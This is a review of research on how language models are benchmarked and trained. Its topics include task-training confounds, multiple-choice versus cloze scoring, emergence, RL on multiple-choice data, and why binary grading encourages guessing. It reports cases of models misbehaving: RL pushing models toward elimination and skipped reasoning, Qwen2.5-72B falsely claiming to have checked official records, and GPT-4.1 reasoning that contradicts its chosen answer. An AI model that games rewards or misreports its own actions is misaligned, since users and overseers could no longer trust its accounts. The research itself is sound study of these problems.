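The researchers split 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it. A newer model might score higher only because its developer used more computation to train it, so they estimated each model's pretraining compute *C*, the number of arithmetic operations, as six times its parameters times its training tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B took almost as many, 7.2 × 10²³, because Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens.

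They then fitted this equation to the scores:

*A* = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*

- *A* is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
- *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU.
- *c*ₑ is the "point of emergence", the level of log *C* below which models only guess. The max function sets the first term to zero for these models.
- *α* is the accuracy a model gains for each further unit of log *C*.
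- *N* is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, so *θ* is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute.
- *ε* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

If *α* is 0.2 for each tenfold increase in compute and models start to score above chance at 10²² operations, an older model with 10²³·⁵ operations would score 0.25 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 55%. If *θ* is 0.073, a newer model with the same compute would score 62.3%. The equation gives every newer model the same advantage whatever its size, so *θ* is only an average.

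The estimates of *θ* were 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Both were statistically significant, and the equation accounted for more than 90% of the variation in scores on each benchmark. Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 changed the estimates by only a few points.

### The same preparation for every model

To test whether task training explained this lead, the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 worked math examples. They trained each model on three passes through the dataset.

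The lead then shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks, too little to be statistically significant. Older models had gained much more from the fine-tuning than newer ones, as one would expect if the newer models had already seen plenty of similar material. Some older models that had been guessing at random improved by double digits.

Models with more pretraining compute still did better after fine-tuning, so it had not erased all the real differences between models. On MMLU, the equation fitted the scores even more closely than before. To check whether their settings favoured older models, the researchers gave each newer model the best of five learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the parameters. The gap stayed at half a point. The procedure was not entirely neutral, though, because the researchers used a lower learning rate for the Qwen 2 models and four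 others, all from after the cutoff, which lost accuracy at the standard rate.

The adjustment also changed how the models compared with each other. On MMLU, models moved 4.8 places in the ranking on average, and one moved 16. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and every model in the older Pythia family scored no better than chance. After fine-tuning, the three families improved with compute in much the same way. In a separate test of 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, the newer models' lead similarly fell from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

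### Recreating the lead with older models

If task training explains the newer models' lead, giving older models the same training should produce a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the larger models from before November 2023 on one pass through the task data. The fine-tuned versions outscored the unmodified ones by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These leads are slightly larger than those of the newer models, perhaps because some newer models had little or no task training. When the researchers then fine-tuned both groups, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

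They also trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones by their compute and accuracy. Using GSM8K scores, it was right 73.9% of the time. After the older models had trained on 64,000 task examples, it was right only 52.5% of the time, hardly better than chance. The MMLU results followed the same pattern.

This experiment shows that a modest amount of task data is enough to produce the lead. Other changes in training could have had a similar effect, so the experiment cannot establish that task data caused the newer models' lead.

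### The same questions with and without listed options

For the second check, the researchers changed the format of the test and left the models alone. MMLU lists the options in the prompt, and the tester takes the letter to which the model gives the highest probability:

chosen letter = the *s* that maximises *P*(*s* | question and all options)

Under cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester compares the probabilities of the answer texts:

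chosen answer = the *c* that maximises *P*(*c* | question)

ARC Challenge (the harder part of the ARC science questions) and HellaSwag (which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene) normally use cloze scoring. The researchers ran both that way, then again with the questions rewritten in the style of MMLU. They also ran MMLU with cloze scoring. The table shows the gap, in points, between newer and older models at equal compute.

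| Benchmark | Cloze scoring | Listed options | Listed options, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

The gaps between newer and older models were statistically significant only when the options were listed and the models had not been fine-tuned. If the newer models had memorised questions with their answers, they should have assigned higher probability to the correct answer texts and led under cloze scoring too. Their lead appeared only when they had to choose a letter, so it probably came from a general skill at answering multiple-choice questions. For all three benchmarks, the models were fine-tuned on MMLU's practice set, which suggests that the preparation needs to match the type of task more than the particular test.

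Some contamination could still have contributed, for instance if a model had memorised a question along with the letter of its answer. This check doesn't work for GSM8K, which has no answer options to remove. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard that included both benchmarks, had also warned that some instruction datasets contained GSM8K. The evidence for a format skill is therefore much better for MMLU than for GSM8K.

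### Learning to name a letter

The skill in question is called symbol binding. A model that favours "Paris" has to connect it with the letter B and then produce "B". Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, studied this skill in OLMo-1B, a model with one billion parameters. They took ten checkpoints from its pretraining and fine-tuned each on 32,000 multiple-choice examples, half of them science questions from SciQ and half commonsense questions from SWAG. These are some of the results for the final checkpoint:

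| Test | Chance | Listed options | Cloze scoring | Listed options, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 25.0% | 24.6% | 58.6% | 95.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 25.0% | 24.7% | 46.1% | 57.9% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50.0% | 51.6% | 73.4% | 62.4% |
| CopyColors, four options | 25.0% | 31.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| CopyColors, ten options | 10.0% | 9.0% | 97.0% | 85.0% |

CopyColors is a synthetic test that isolates the ability to follow the multiple-choice format. With four options, the model ranked the correct text highest 97% of the time but named the correct letter only 31% of the time. A developer who tested it only with listed options would have concluded that it had almost no knowledge. Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not improve its letter answers.

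The same problem affects decisions during training. On ARC-Easy, only the scores after fine-tuning rose steadily from one checkpoint to the next, while the others were flat or erratic. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, a report on a competition to design tests for early training, found that switching MMLU to cloze scoring, which takes less compute than fine-tuning, produced useful learning curves when the standard version did not.

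But fine-tuning taught OLMo-1B more than how to answer with letters. Accuracy kept rising as the SWAG examples increased to 50,000, which seems like more than a model would need to learn a format. The subject of the examples also mattered. After fine-tuning on SWAG alone, the model scored 50.5% on SciQ, lower than it had scored with cloze scoring and no fine-tuning. It reached the 95.1% shown in the table after fine-tuning on other SciQ questions. Fine-tuning on a test's format can therefore also improve the knowledge that the test is meant to measure.

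The skill of answering with a letter can fail to carry over to questions with more options. After training only on SWAG, which has four options, the model scored 67% on the four-option version of CopyColors and 15% on the ten-option version. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar limit with MMLU-Pro, which has ten options. Fine-tuning on their data, mostly questions with four options, reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. When they removed six wrong options from every question, the remaining lead was 1.6 points and no longer statistically significant.

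### What cloze scoring misses

Cloze scores also depend on more than knowledge. A model spreads its probability over every way of expressing an idea, so a correct answer can lose to a wrong one because it uses a rarer word. Bunn and colleagues give the example of a question about how a man feels after his model has overfitted his data. If the correct option is "disheartened", the language model being tested may put most of its probability on "disappointed", which isn't an option, and give "bored" a higher probability than "disheartened" because "bored" is a more common word. Cloze scoring also cannot handle an option such as "all of the above", because the prompt doesn't include the other options.

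The better format depends on the task. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models on eight benchmarks without worked examples in the prompt. These are five of the average scores:

| Benchmark | Listed options | Cloze scoring |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous references) | 58.1% | 65.6% |

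Questions such as "Which of the following is a renewable energy source?" can't be answered without their options. HellaSwag items break off in the middle of a scene, so completing them resembles the text prediction that language models are pretrained to do. Adding up to ten worked examples to the prompt narrowed the difference between formats but often did not eliminate it. Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier to choose the format for each question from signals of the models' preferences. This raised scores more reliably than handwritten rules based on the questions' grammar.

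These results weaken the cloze check on MMLU, because the low scores partly reflect questions that make little sense without their options. An insensitive test could miss a real difference between newer and older models, but cloze scores on MMLU rose smoothly with compute, so the test could detect at least some improvement. HellaSwag gives better evidence because cloze scoring suits it, and newer models had no significant lead on it until the researchers listed the options.

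### What the causal claim assumes

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate how much of newer models' lead was caused by task training. In their causal model, a model's date affects its accuracy through compute, task training and other improvements in methods. Fine-tuning is meant to bring every model to the same level of task training. They then attribute the part of the lead that disappears to task training and the rest to other improvements.

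On MMLU, task training accounts for an estimated 7.1 points and everything else for −0.4, with standard errors of 1.8 and 0.9. On GSM8K, the estimates are 16.8 points and 0.0, each with a standard error of 3.2. The 95% intervals for GSM8K extend about six points in either direction, so the data are compatible with other improvements worth several points.

The interpretation depends on several assumptions. Fine-tuning at the end must have about the same effect as mixing task data into pretraining. It must also bring every model to the point where more task training adds nothing, because the newer models started with an unknown amount. The older models caught up, which supports this but does not prove it. The calculation also assumes that the effects simply add up and that no hidden factor influences both task training and accuracy.

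Grouping models by date is crude. When the researchers grouped them by language instead, models trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning removed both leads as well. The researchers treat this as support for their method because the two groupings only partly overlap.

The adjustment worked less well on some other tests. On the hardest problems in MATH, the newer models' lead fell only from 1.6 points to 1.3 and remained significant. The fine-tuning data may have been a poor match, since it contained far less formatted algebra than the test, but the newer models may also be better at mathematics.

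### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Small models score at chance on MMLU, and accuracy starts to climb only above a certain amount of compute. Researchers call this emergence. It makes a large model's abilities hard to predict from small models, which matters for planning and safety.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that most of these jumps come from the choice of metric. If an answer counts only when all ten of its tokens are right, a model that gets each token right 70% of the time will succeed on about 3% of the questions, and a model with 95% accuracy per token will succeed on about 60%. The score may therefore jump even though the underlying skill improves gradually.

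On multiple-choice questions, accuracy can hide gradual progress in another way. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 10% and the wrong ones 40%, 25% and 25%. After more training, it gives the correct option 30% and the wrong ones 40%, 15% and 15%. It still chooses the same wrong answer, so its accuracy hasn't changed. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between these probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Lower is better, and here the score falls from 1.10 to 0.70. If the metric were responsible for the jump on MMLU, switching to the Brier score should smooth it out.

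Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a sharp improvement even with the Brier score, both on MMLU and on the multiple-choice versions of ARC and HellaSwag. When they kept accuracy as the metric but switched to cloze scoring, the improvement was much smoother. On these benchmarks, the jump seems to come mostly from the need to handle lettered options, which small models can't yet do.

Task training also made accuracy begin to climb in smaller models. Among the older models, MMLU accuracy began to climb at around 10²² operations, the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After training on 64,000 task examples, it began to climb at around 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of Pythia 410M. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before this training and 95% after it. GSM8K showed the same pattern, although raising the share from 52% to 86% took 320,000 examples.

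Both explanations can be right, for different tests. Scores can jump because a strict metric requires a long answer to be perfect, or because the format is unfamiliar and a model that has learned the answer can't give it in the required form. Training on the task did not entirely remove the threshold, since its fitted value was still above the smallest Pythia models.

### When a fact becomes available in each format

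The explanation so far assumes that a model stores a fact once and then learns different ways of reporting it. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested this assumption on 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. They asked the checkpoints for 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, in six formats: completing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right option, choosing the wrong option and judging whether a statement is true.

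They counted a fact as available in a format once the model gave the correct answer an average probability above 0.6, after a correction for guessing, over ten different wordings. They counted the model as competent in a format once at least a quarter of the facts were available in it. If the model stores each fact only once, then for a fact *f* and a format *t*,

*E*(*f*, *t*) ≤ max(*E*(*f*, any other format), *E*(*t*))

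where *E* is the training step at which something first becomes available. Suppose the model can name the capital of France in answer to an open question from step 85,000 and becomes competent at multiple choice at step 99,000. It should then be able to pick Paris from a list by step 99,000.

In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases, the fact was not available by the expected step. The figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%. The 7B model also became competent at the formats at very different times. It could handle completion and filling in blanks by step 70,000, open questions by 85,000 and multiple choice by 99,000. It did not become competent at choosing the wrong option until step 868,000, or at judging statements until the last stage of pretraining.

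The model's ability to pick a fact from multiple-choice options was a poor sign that it could produce the fact. Excluding true-or-false judgements, facts the model could already pick from options became available in another format on time in only 3% to 42% of cases, depending on the pair of formats. For facts it could already produce, the range was 40% to 90%. Recognising an answer probably takes less knowledge than producing it.

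The researchers also searched other trained models for small groups of components that a model needed for one fact in one format. In a representative test on countries' official languages, switching off such a group reduced accuracy in the intended format by 29% to 89%, while accuracy in other formats or on other facts changed by no more than 8%.

Knowledge in these models therefore seems to be partly tied to format, which complicates the idea that newer models had the same knowledge as older ones and a better grasp of multiple choice. They may have learned some facts from multiple-choice data that they can recall only when answering multiple-choice questions. Knowledge is far from completely separated by format, though, since in the final model, which fact was tested explained more of the variation than the particular pairing of fact and format did. The experiments also cover only simple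 facts, and Elhelo and colleagues leave open whether the formats in the training data caused the separation.

### Learning the task as real progress

A developer could reasonably reply that a model that has learned to do the tests has learned something. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider training on the test task cheating. They compare it to training at high altitude, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban it, and it became a normal way to prepare. By analogy, they want every model to have the same preparation before a comparison.

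The reply is more convincing for GSM8K than for MMLU. Someone with an arithmetic problem wants a worked solution and a correct number, which is also what GSM8K requires, so a model that improved by practising such problems is more useful. Choosing the letter of the right answer, as MMLU requires, is much less useful outside exams. Few of the real chatbot requests that Raman and colleagues examined resembled multiple-choice questions.

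Some progress remained after fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B and took a similar amount of compute to train, but it is much cheaper to run and adapt. The researchers also compared the best accuracy available at each level of compute before and after November 2023. The fine-tuning adjustment shrank the improvement to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

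Developers can gain a lot by choosing pretraining data that resembles benchmarks. Apple's *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method called BETR, which the researchers used to select data resembling ten benchmarks at once. On one large collection of web text, BETR matched the results of an established filtering method with 55% of the compute, and those of unfiltered data with 21%. It beat all the alternatives on every benchmark except MMLU on that collection, and on every benchmark except WinoGrande on another.

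In another experiment, the Apple researchers chose the data to suit a single benchmark. The model did very well on that benchmark but often did worse on the others. Choosing data to suit all ten benchmarks gave more balanced results. Whether matching data to tests improves a model in general may therefore depend on how broad the set of tests is. A developer who tracks only multiple-choice science questions could make a model worse at other tasks without noticing.

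Preparing models equally for a test can help separate familiarity with the task from ability, and it made rankings more consistent in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces that paper's practice examples with reinforcement learning at test time, which needs no separate training data. Model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, had differed considerably but became much more consistent after this training. Since the models received no new worked solutions, part of the original disagreement probably came from how familiar each model was with the task.

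### Public questions and saturation

Keeping test questions secret can prevent contamination, but developers can still train on similar questions. If leaked questions were the main reason scores converge, public benchmarks should lose their usefulness faster than private ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 60 text benchmarks.

They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the leading models. Their index compares the best score *s*₁ with the fifth-best score *s*₅:

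*S* = exp(−[(*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE]²)

SE is the estimated standard error of the difference. It shrinks as the number of questions grows, but the calculation uses the square root of that number to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. On a test with 10,000 questions where the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 88%, the standard error is 4.4 points and the index is about 0.8. If the fifth-best model scored 85%, the index would be about 0.3. Values of 0.7 or more count as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

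Public and private benchmarks had similar levels of saturation. Saturation was also similar between the 28 benchmarks with closed formats, such as multiple choice, and the 31 with open-ended answers. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated. Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

The lack of a difference between public and private tests is consistent with the idea that developers train on tasks as well as on leaked items, but only four of the benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. The comparison of formats is better balanced. It suggests that switching to open-ended questions won't by itself keep a benchmark useful for longer, perhaps because developers can train models for those too. The finding about size follows partly from how the index is defined, because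 more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers *S*.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can also mean that models have mastered a task. Their index measures only how close the leading models' scores are, so it can't detect score inflation that all of them share.

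## Reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions and on open-ended rewrites

Multiple-choice questions are as convenient for reinforcement learning as they are for testing, because a program can check a letter answer instantly. They are especially common in public training data for models that reason about images. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts their share at 43% of the data for Mixed-R1, 45% for VL-Rethinker and 80% for R1-OneVision. But according to Guo and colleagues, the teams behind the Chinese models Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 discard such questions or convert them to open-ended ones because they believe the format harms training.

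### How bad reasoning earns full reward

Suppose GRPO samples eight attempts at a four-option question that the model can't solve, and each attempt ends in a blind guess. On average, two guesses are right. Those two attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so training reinforces the mistaken reasoning that came before the lucky guesses. If only one guess is right, its advantage is +2.65. All eight guesses miss in only 10% of groups (¾⁸). If the question were open-ended, all eight attempts would almost always fail, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

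Lucky guesses may do limited damage, because over thousands of questions they favour no particular way of reasoning. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites one study in which performance stayed within a point of error-free training when up to 20% of rewards were wrong, and another in which systematic errors delayed training, stalled it or made it collapse.

Elimination produces systematic errors in how attempts are rewarded. Suppose four of eight attempts try to work the problem out, fail, and guess among all four options. The other four skip the working, rule out two options and guess between the remaining two. On average, one of the first four attempts is right and two of the other four are. Correct attempts get +1.29 and wrong ones −0.77, so the attempts that tried to solve the problem average −0.26 and those that eliminated options average +0.26. Over many questions, training would push the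 model towards elimination. Guo and colleagues point to an earlier medical model, Med-RLVR, which learned to skip its reasoning and go straight to an answer.

### More wrong options or better ones

Guo and colleagues write the chance that an attempt with flawed reasoning still picks the right option as

*P*(correct | flawed reasoning) = (1 − *λ*)*s* + *λ*/*n*

Here *n* is the number of options, *λ* is the weight of random guessing, and *s* is the chance that the model prefers the right option anyway because the others are unconvincing. If *λ* is 0.5, *s* is 0.6 and there are four options, the result is 42.5%. Increasing the number of options to ten lowers it to 35%. Keeping four options but making the wrong ones tempting enough to halve *s* lowers it to 27.5%.

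To test both remedies, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on about 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, changing only the wrong options. In a sample of responses, the share that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning was 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with ten. But training on ten options did not produce a better model on every test:

| Model and training | Two-option test | Ten-option test |
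|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, two options | 80.3% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ten options | 77.0% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2-7B, two options | 77.6% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2-7B, ten options | 68.7% | 50.1% |

Each copy did better on the test that matched its training, which suggests the models learned something specific to the number of options.

The researchers then trained the models on two-option questions in which the wrong option was the one the model had chosen most often, the one it had chosen least often, or a random one. On the ten-option test, Llama scored 53.2%, 49.4% and 52.4% respectively, and Qwen2 scored 47.0%, 39.9% and 46.7%. Training with the least-chosen options clearly lowered scores compared with random ones, while the most-chosen options were barely better than random. With the least-chosen options, whole groups of sampled answers were soon correct, which left the models nothing to learn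 from, and their responses became shorter.

Guo and colleagues conclude that developers should improve the options in multiple-choice questions rather than remove them. In their method, a language model writes new wrong options over seven rounds, and those that mislead the model being trained replace weaker ones. After training on medical questions improved this way, Qwen2 averaged 42.6% on five medical tests and Llama averaged 51.9%. Training on short-answer versions of the questions gave averages of 40.9% and 50.9% with the best of three conversion methods.

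This comparison favours multiple choice because four of the five tests used it. On the fifth, PubMedQA, where the answer is yes, no or maybe, training on the improved options beat all three conversions for Qwen2 but lost to all three for Llama. The study therefore offers little evidence about how multiple-choice training affects answers a model has to write itself.

### How ReVeL rewrites a question

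Liu, Li and colleagues studied that effect directly. They first measured how much models depend on options by adding five plausible wrong answers to each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy rose by more than blind guessing among six options could explain. Asked when South Dakota legislators introduced a resolution against Governor Kristi Noem, Qwen2.5-72B answered February 18, 2021 without options, but correctly chose February 24, 2022 when given them. Both responses included a claim to have consulted official records, though the model had not searched anything.

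The researchers also replaced the correct option with "none of the above". In an example from the supplement to the conference version, *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2026), GPT-4.1 noted a painting's matte finish and correctly chose egg tempera. When egg tempera was no longer an option, GPT-4.1 described the same painting as having the rich texture of oil paint. On questions that a model got right before the change and wrong after it, the model's reasoning contradicted its choice in 12% to 22% of cases before and 47% to 64% after, depending on the model. These figures overstate how often models contradict themselves in general, because they cover only questions the models got wrong after the change.

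Their system, ReVeL (Rewrite and Verify by LLM), uses a language model to turn multiple-choice questions into ones without a choice of letters. It sorts them into four types:

| Type | Example | Required answer | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | The efficiency and power of a refrigeration cycle | Two numbers, in stated units | Program |
| Keyword | The maker of a car in a photograph | "BMW" or a listed equivalent | Program |
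| Open answer | Goya's professional position when he made a work | A short phrase | Model grader |
| Option by option | What a car is about to do | "True" or "false" for each original option | Program |

A program could grade about 70% to 96% of the rewritten questions, depending on the benchmark. The combined system graded 98.5% of 600 responses correctly, compared with 97.3% when a model graded all of them.

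Scores fell sharply on the rewritten tests, even for leading models of the time. GPT-5 dropped from 79.2% to 59.5% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. Guessing among four options would raise a 59.5% score to about 70%, so guessing could account for about half of the drop. The option-by-option questions are also harder because the model has to judge each statement separately, without the information that only one is right. When seven models were tested on a related benchmark, they marked more than one statement as true in 63% to 86% of their wrong answers.

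### What training on each format changed

Liu, Li and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two small vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. They tested the models with answer options, and also without options on the questions that still make sense without them. The figures show accuracy before and after training.

| Test and model | With options | Without options |
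|---|---|---|
| MMMU, 3B | 46.6% → 50.9% | 11.8% → 11.6% |
| MMMU, 7B | 51.6% → 56.4% | 21.4% → 17.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, 3B | 39.5% → 47.4% | 21.1% → 20.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, 7B | 53.4% → 53.6% | 27.6% → 27.0% |

The table supports a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that multiple-choice training hurts open-ended answers. Only the 7B model's open-ended score on MMMU fell noticeably, by about 17 answers out of roughly 400. The other three scores fell by less than a point. Across the four rows, about three-quarters of the widening gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores comes from multiple-choice gains that did not carry over to open-ended questions.

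The evidence of harm is better on the fully rewritten tests. These averages cover MMMU, MMLU-Pro, the science benchmark EMMA and MME-RealWorld, which uses everyday images:

| Training data | 3B, options | 3B, rewritten | 7B, options | 7B, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 21.3% | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| Multiple choice | 40.5% | 19.7% | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| Multiple choice plus ordinary open-ended questions | 41.8% | 21.8% | 47.8% | 29.5% |
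| ReVeL rewrites | 40.7% | 28.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

After multiple-choice training, the 7B model lost 6.6 points on both MMMU and MMLU-Pro. Each test has 900 or more questions, so these losses are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the same model had lost only 0.6 points on MMLU-Pro when the researchers just removed the options. The rewritten version also includes questions that depend on their options, now presented as lists of true-or-false judgements. A model that has practised only naming a letter may do badly on these because the answer format is unfamiliar.

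Training on the rewrites raised accuracy on the rewritten tests by 6.7 points for the 3B model and 5.5 for the 7B model, compared with no training. The paper's summary reports this gain as "about six percentage points". Multiple-choice training did not improve accuracy on these tests, and left the two models 8.3 and 9.3 points behind those trained on the rewrites. Training on the rewrites also helped when the tests included options. Accuracy was within a point of what multiple-choice training achieved, although the models had not practised choosing a letter.

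Some of the six points probably come from practice with ReVeL's answer formats, because the same system rewrote the training questions and the tests. The 3B model improved most on EMMA, from 5.7% to 18.6%, where half of the rewritten questions are true-or-false lists. It gained an average of 4.6 points on the other three benchmarks. The 7B model's overall gain depended less on EMMA, and it gained an average of 5.0 points on the other three.

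More rewritten data did not reliably help. The 20,000 rewritten questions come from two datasets, which the researchers used separately. The table shows results for the smaller one, which has about 5,000 questions. Training on the other 15,000 raised accuracy on the rewritten tests by 7.7 points for the 3B model but only 3.9 for the 7B model. A simpler remedy, adding ordinary open-ended questions to the multiple-choice data, also reversed the loss in both models, but it produced much smaller gains than the rewrites.

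### Using options to make hard problems learnable

Rewriting multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones loses one advantage for reinforcement learning. If a problem is so hard that every open-ended attempt fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, but answer options can make some attempts succeed. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) converted hard open-ended problems into easier formats, such as multiple choice, fine-tuned models on their own successful attempts, and tested whether they could then solve the original problems.

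Models trained on four-option versions solved 11.1% of the original problems, compared with 15.5% for those trained on ten-option versions and 18.9% for those trained on fill-in-the-blank versions. Multiple-choice training can therefore carry over to open-ended answers, but training carried over better when the model had to produce more of the answer itself. The models could have remembered some answers, since these were the same problems in another format, so the researchers also tested them on unseen mathematics problems, where performance held up fairly well.

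### Training on several formats at once

Developers can also train a model on the same question in several formats. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this with fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They took 11,842 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, and wrote each as a multiple-choice question, a true-or-false statement, a fill-in-the-blank item and an open-ended question, with three wordings of each. They kept all versions of a question in the same set, either training or test.

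A model solved a question in a given format if it got at least two of the three wordings right. Robustness is the number of questions solved in all four formats divided by the number solved in at least one. These are the results for GLM4-9B, a model with nine billion parameters:

| Training | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
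| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| 30% of questions in all formats, chosen at random | 90.4% | 17.0% | 18.8% |
| 30% in all formats, chosen for inconsistent results | 90.2% | 17.8% | 19.7% |
| Every question in all formats | 92.2% | 19.6% | 21.3% |

The multiple-choice condition used as many training examples as the two 30% conditions. It raised multiple-choice accuracy from 47.7% to 53.2% and left open-ended accuracy at 26.6%, so the benefit of the mixed data did not come from the number of examples alone. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. It solved 6.7% of questions in all four formats before training, 6.8% after multiple-choice training and 13.4% after training on every format.

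The scores in the first column are inflated, because blind guessing would solve about half of the true-or-false versions. Even after full training, GLM4-9B failed in at least one format on almost four-fifths of the questions it could solve in another. A 32-billion-parameter version had a robustness of 28.9% before any of this training, higher than the smaller model reached after it, and 33.3% afterward. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, full training raised GLM4-9B's open-ended accuracy only from 23.4% to 24.6%, while multiple-choice training lowered it to 22.3%.

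### How far the findings extend

Most of these training experiments used models with three to nine billion parameters. The best evidence that multiple-choice training harms open-ended answers comes from two vision-language models, both in the Qwen2.5 family, tested on four benchmarks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains why results from that family need replication. Random rewards raised a Qwen2.5 mathematics model's accuracy on a popular test by 21.4 points, almost as much as correct rewards did, but did little for Llama and OLMo models. The cause is still disputed, and contamination is one possible explanation. Guo and colleagues chose the older Qwen2 for this reason.

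Many questions are also hard to rewrite as open-ended ones. Liu, Li and colleagues judged that only 48.9% of a sample from MMLU-Pro and 44.1% of MMMU would work without their options. The question of what Georges Seurat wanted to achieve in his Divisionist paintings, for example, has several defensible answers. ReVeL keeps such questions by turning them into true-or-false lists, so the model still sees every option. Liu, Zheng and colleagues removed questions that did not suit all four formats, so their results may not hold for those questions.

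## Accuracy scoring and the incentive to guess: SimpleQA

Removing the answer choices from a question makes lucky guesses rarer, but a guess can still be worth making. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday and names a date anyway has one chance in 365 of being right. Under binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, that guess has a slightly higher expected score than "I don't know". The resulting score is usually accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right.

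Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that binary grading helps explain hallucination, in which chatbots confidently state plausible falsehoods. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

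The argument is that pretraining leaves a model with false beliefs about rare facts, and that the model keeps guessing because developers optimise it for benchmarks, most of which give no credit for admitting ignorance. The claims about pretraining and scoring rest on mathematics, but the claim about developers is empirical and has much less evidence.

### Errors that pretraining leaves behind

Kalai and colleagues first show that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. They do this by using a base model as a classifier. Suppose the plausible statements on some subject consist of a set of valid ones, *V*, and a set of errors, *E*. A test mixes equal numbers of valid statements, taken from the training distribution, and randomly chosen errors. The classifier labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where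 |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If the classifier is wrong on a fraction *m* of this test, the share of errors in the model's own output is at least

2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The term *δ* measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and the probability those statements have in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could fit its training text better by rescaling its probabilities.

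If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, the classifier can do no better than chance at telling the right date from the 364 wrong ones. *m* is therefore close to ½, and the model will be wrong almost every time it names a date.

For facts that follow no pattern, the researchers derive a bound from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the data. If many facts have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all, a principle that goes back to Alan Turing. With *N* training examples and at least *k* wrong answers to each question, the error rate is, with a probability of at least 99%, no lower than

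singleton rate − 2/*k* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

If the singleton rate is 20%, each person has 364 possible wrong dates, and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is about 18% with 100 million training examples. With one million, it is about 8% because the correction for sample size is larger.

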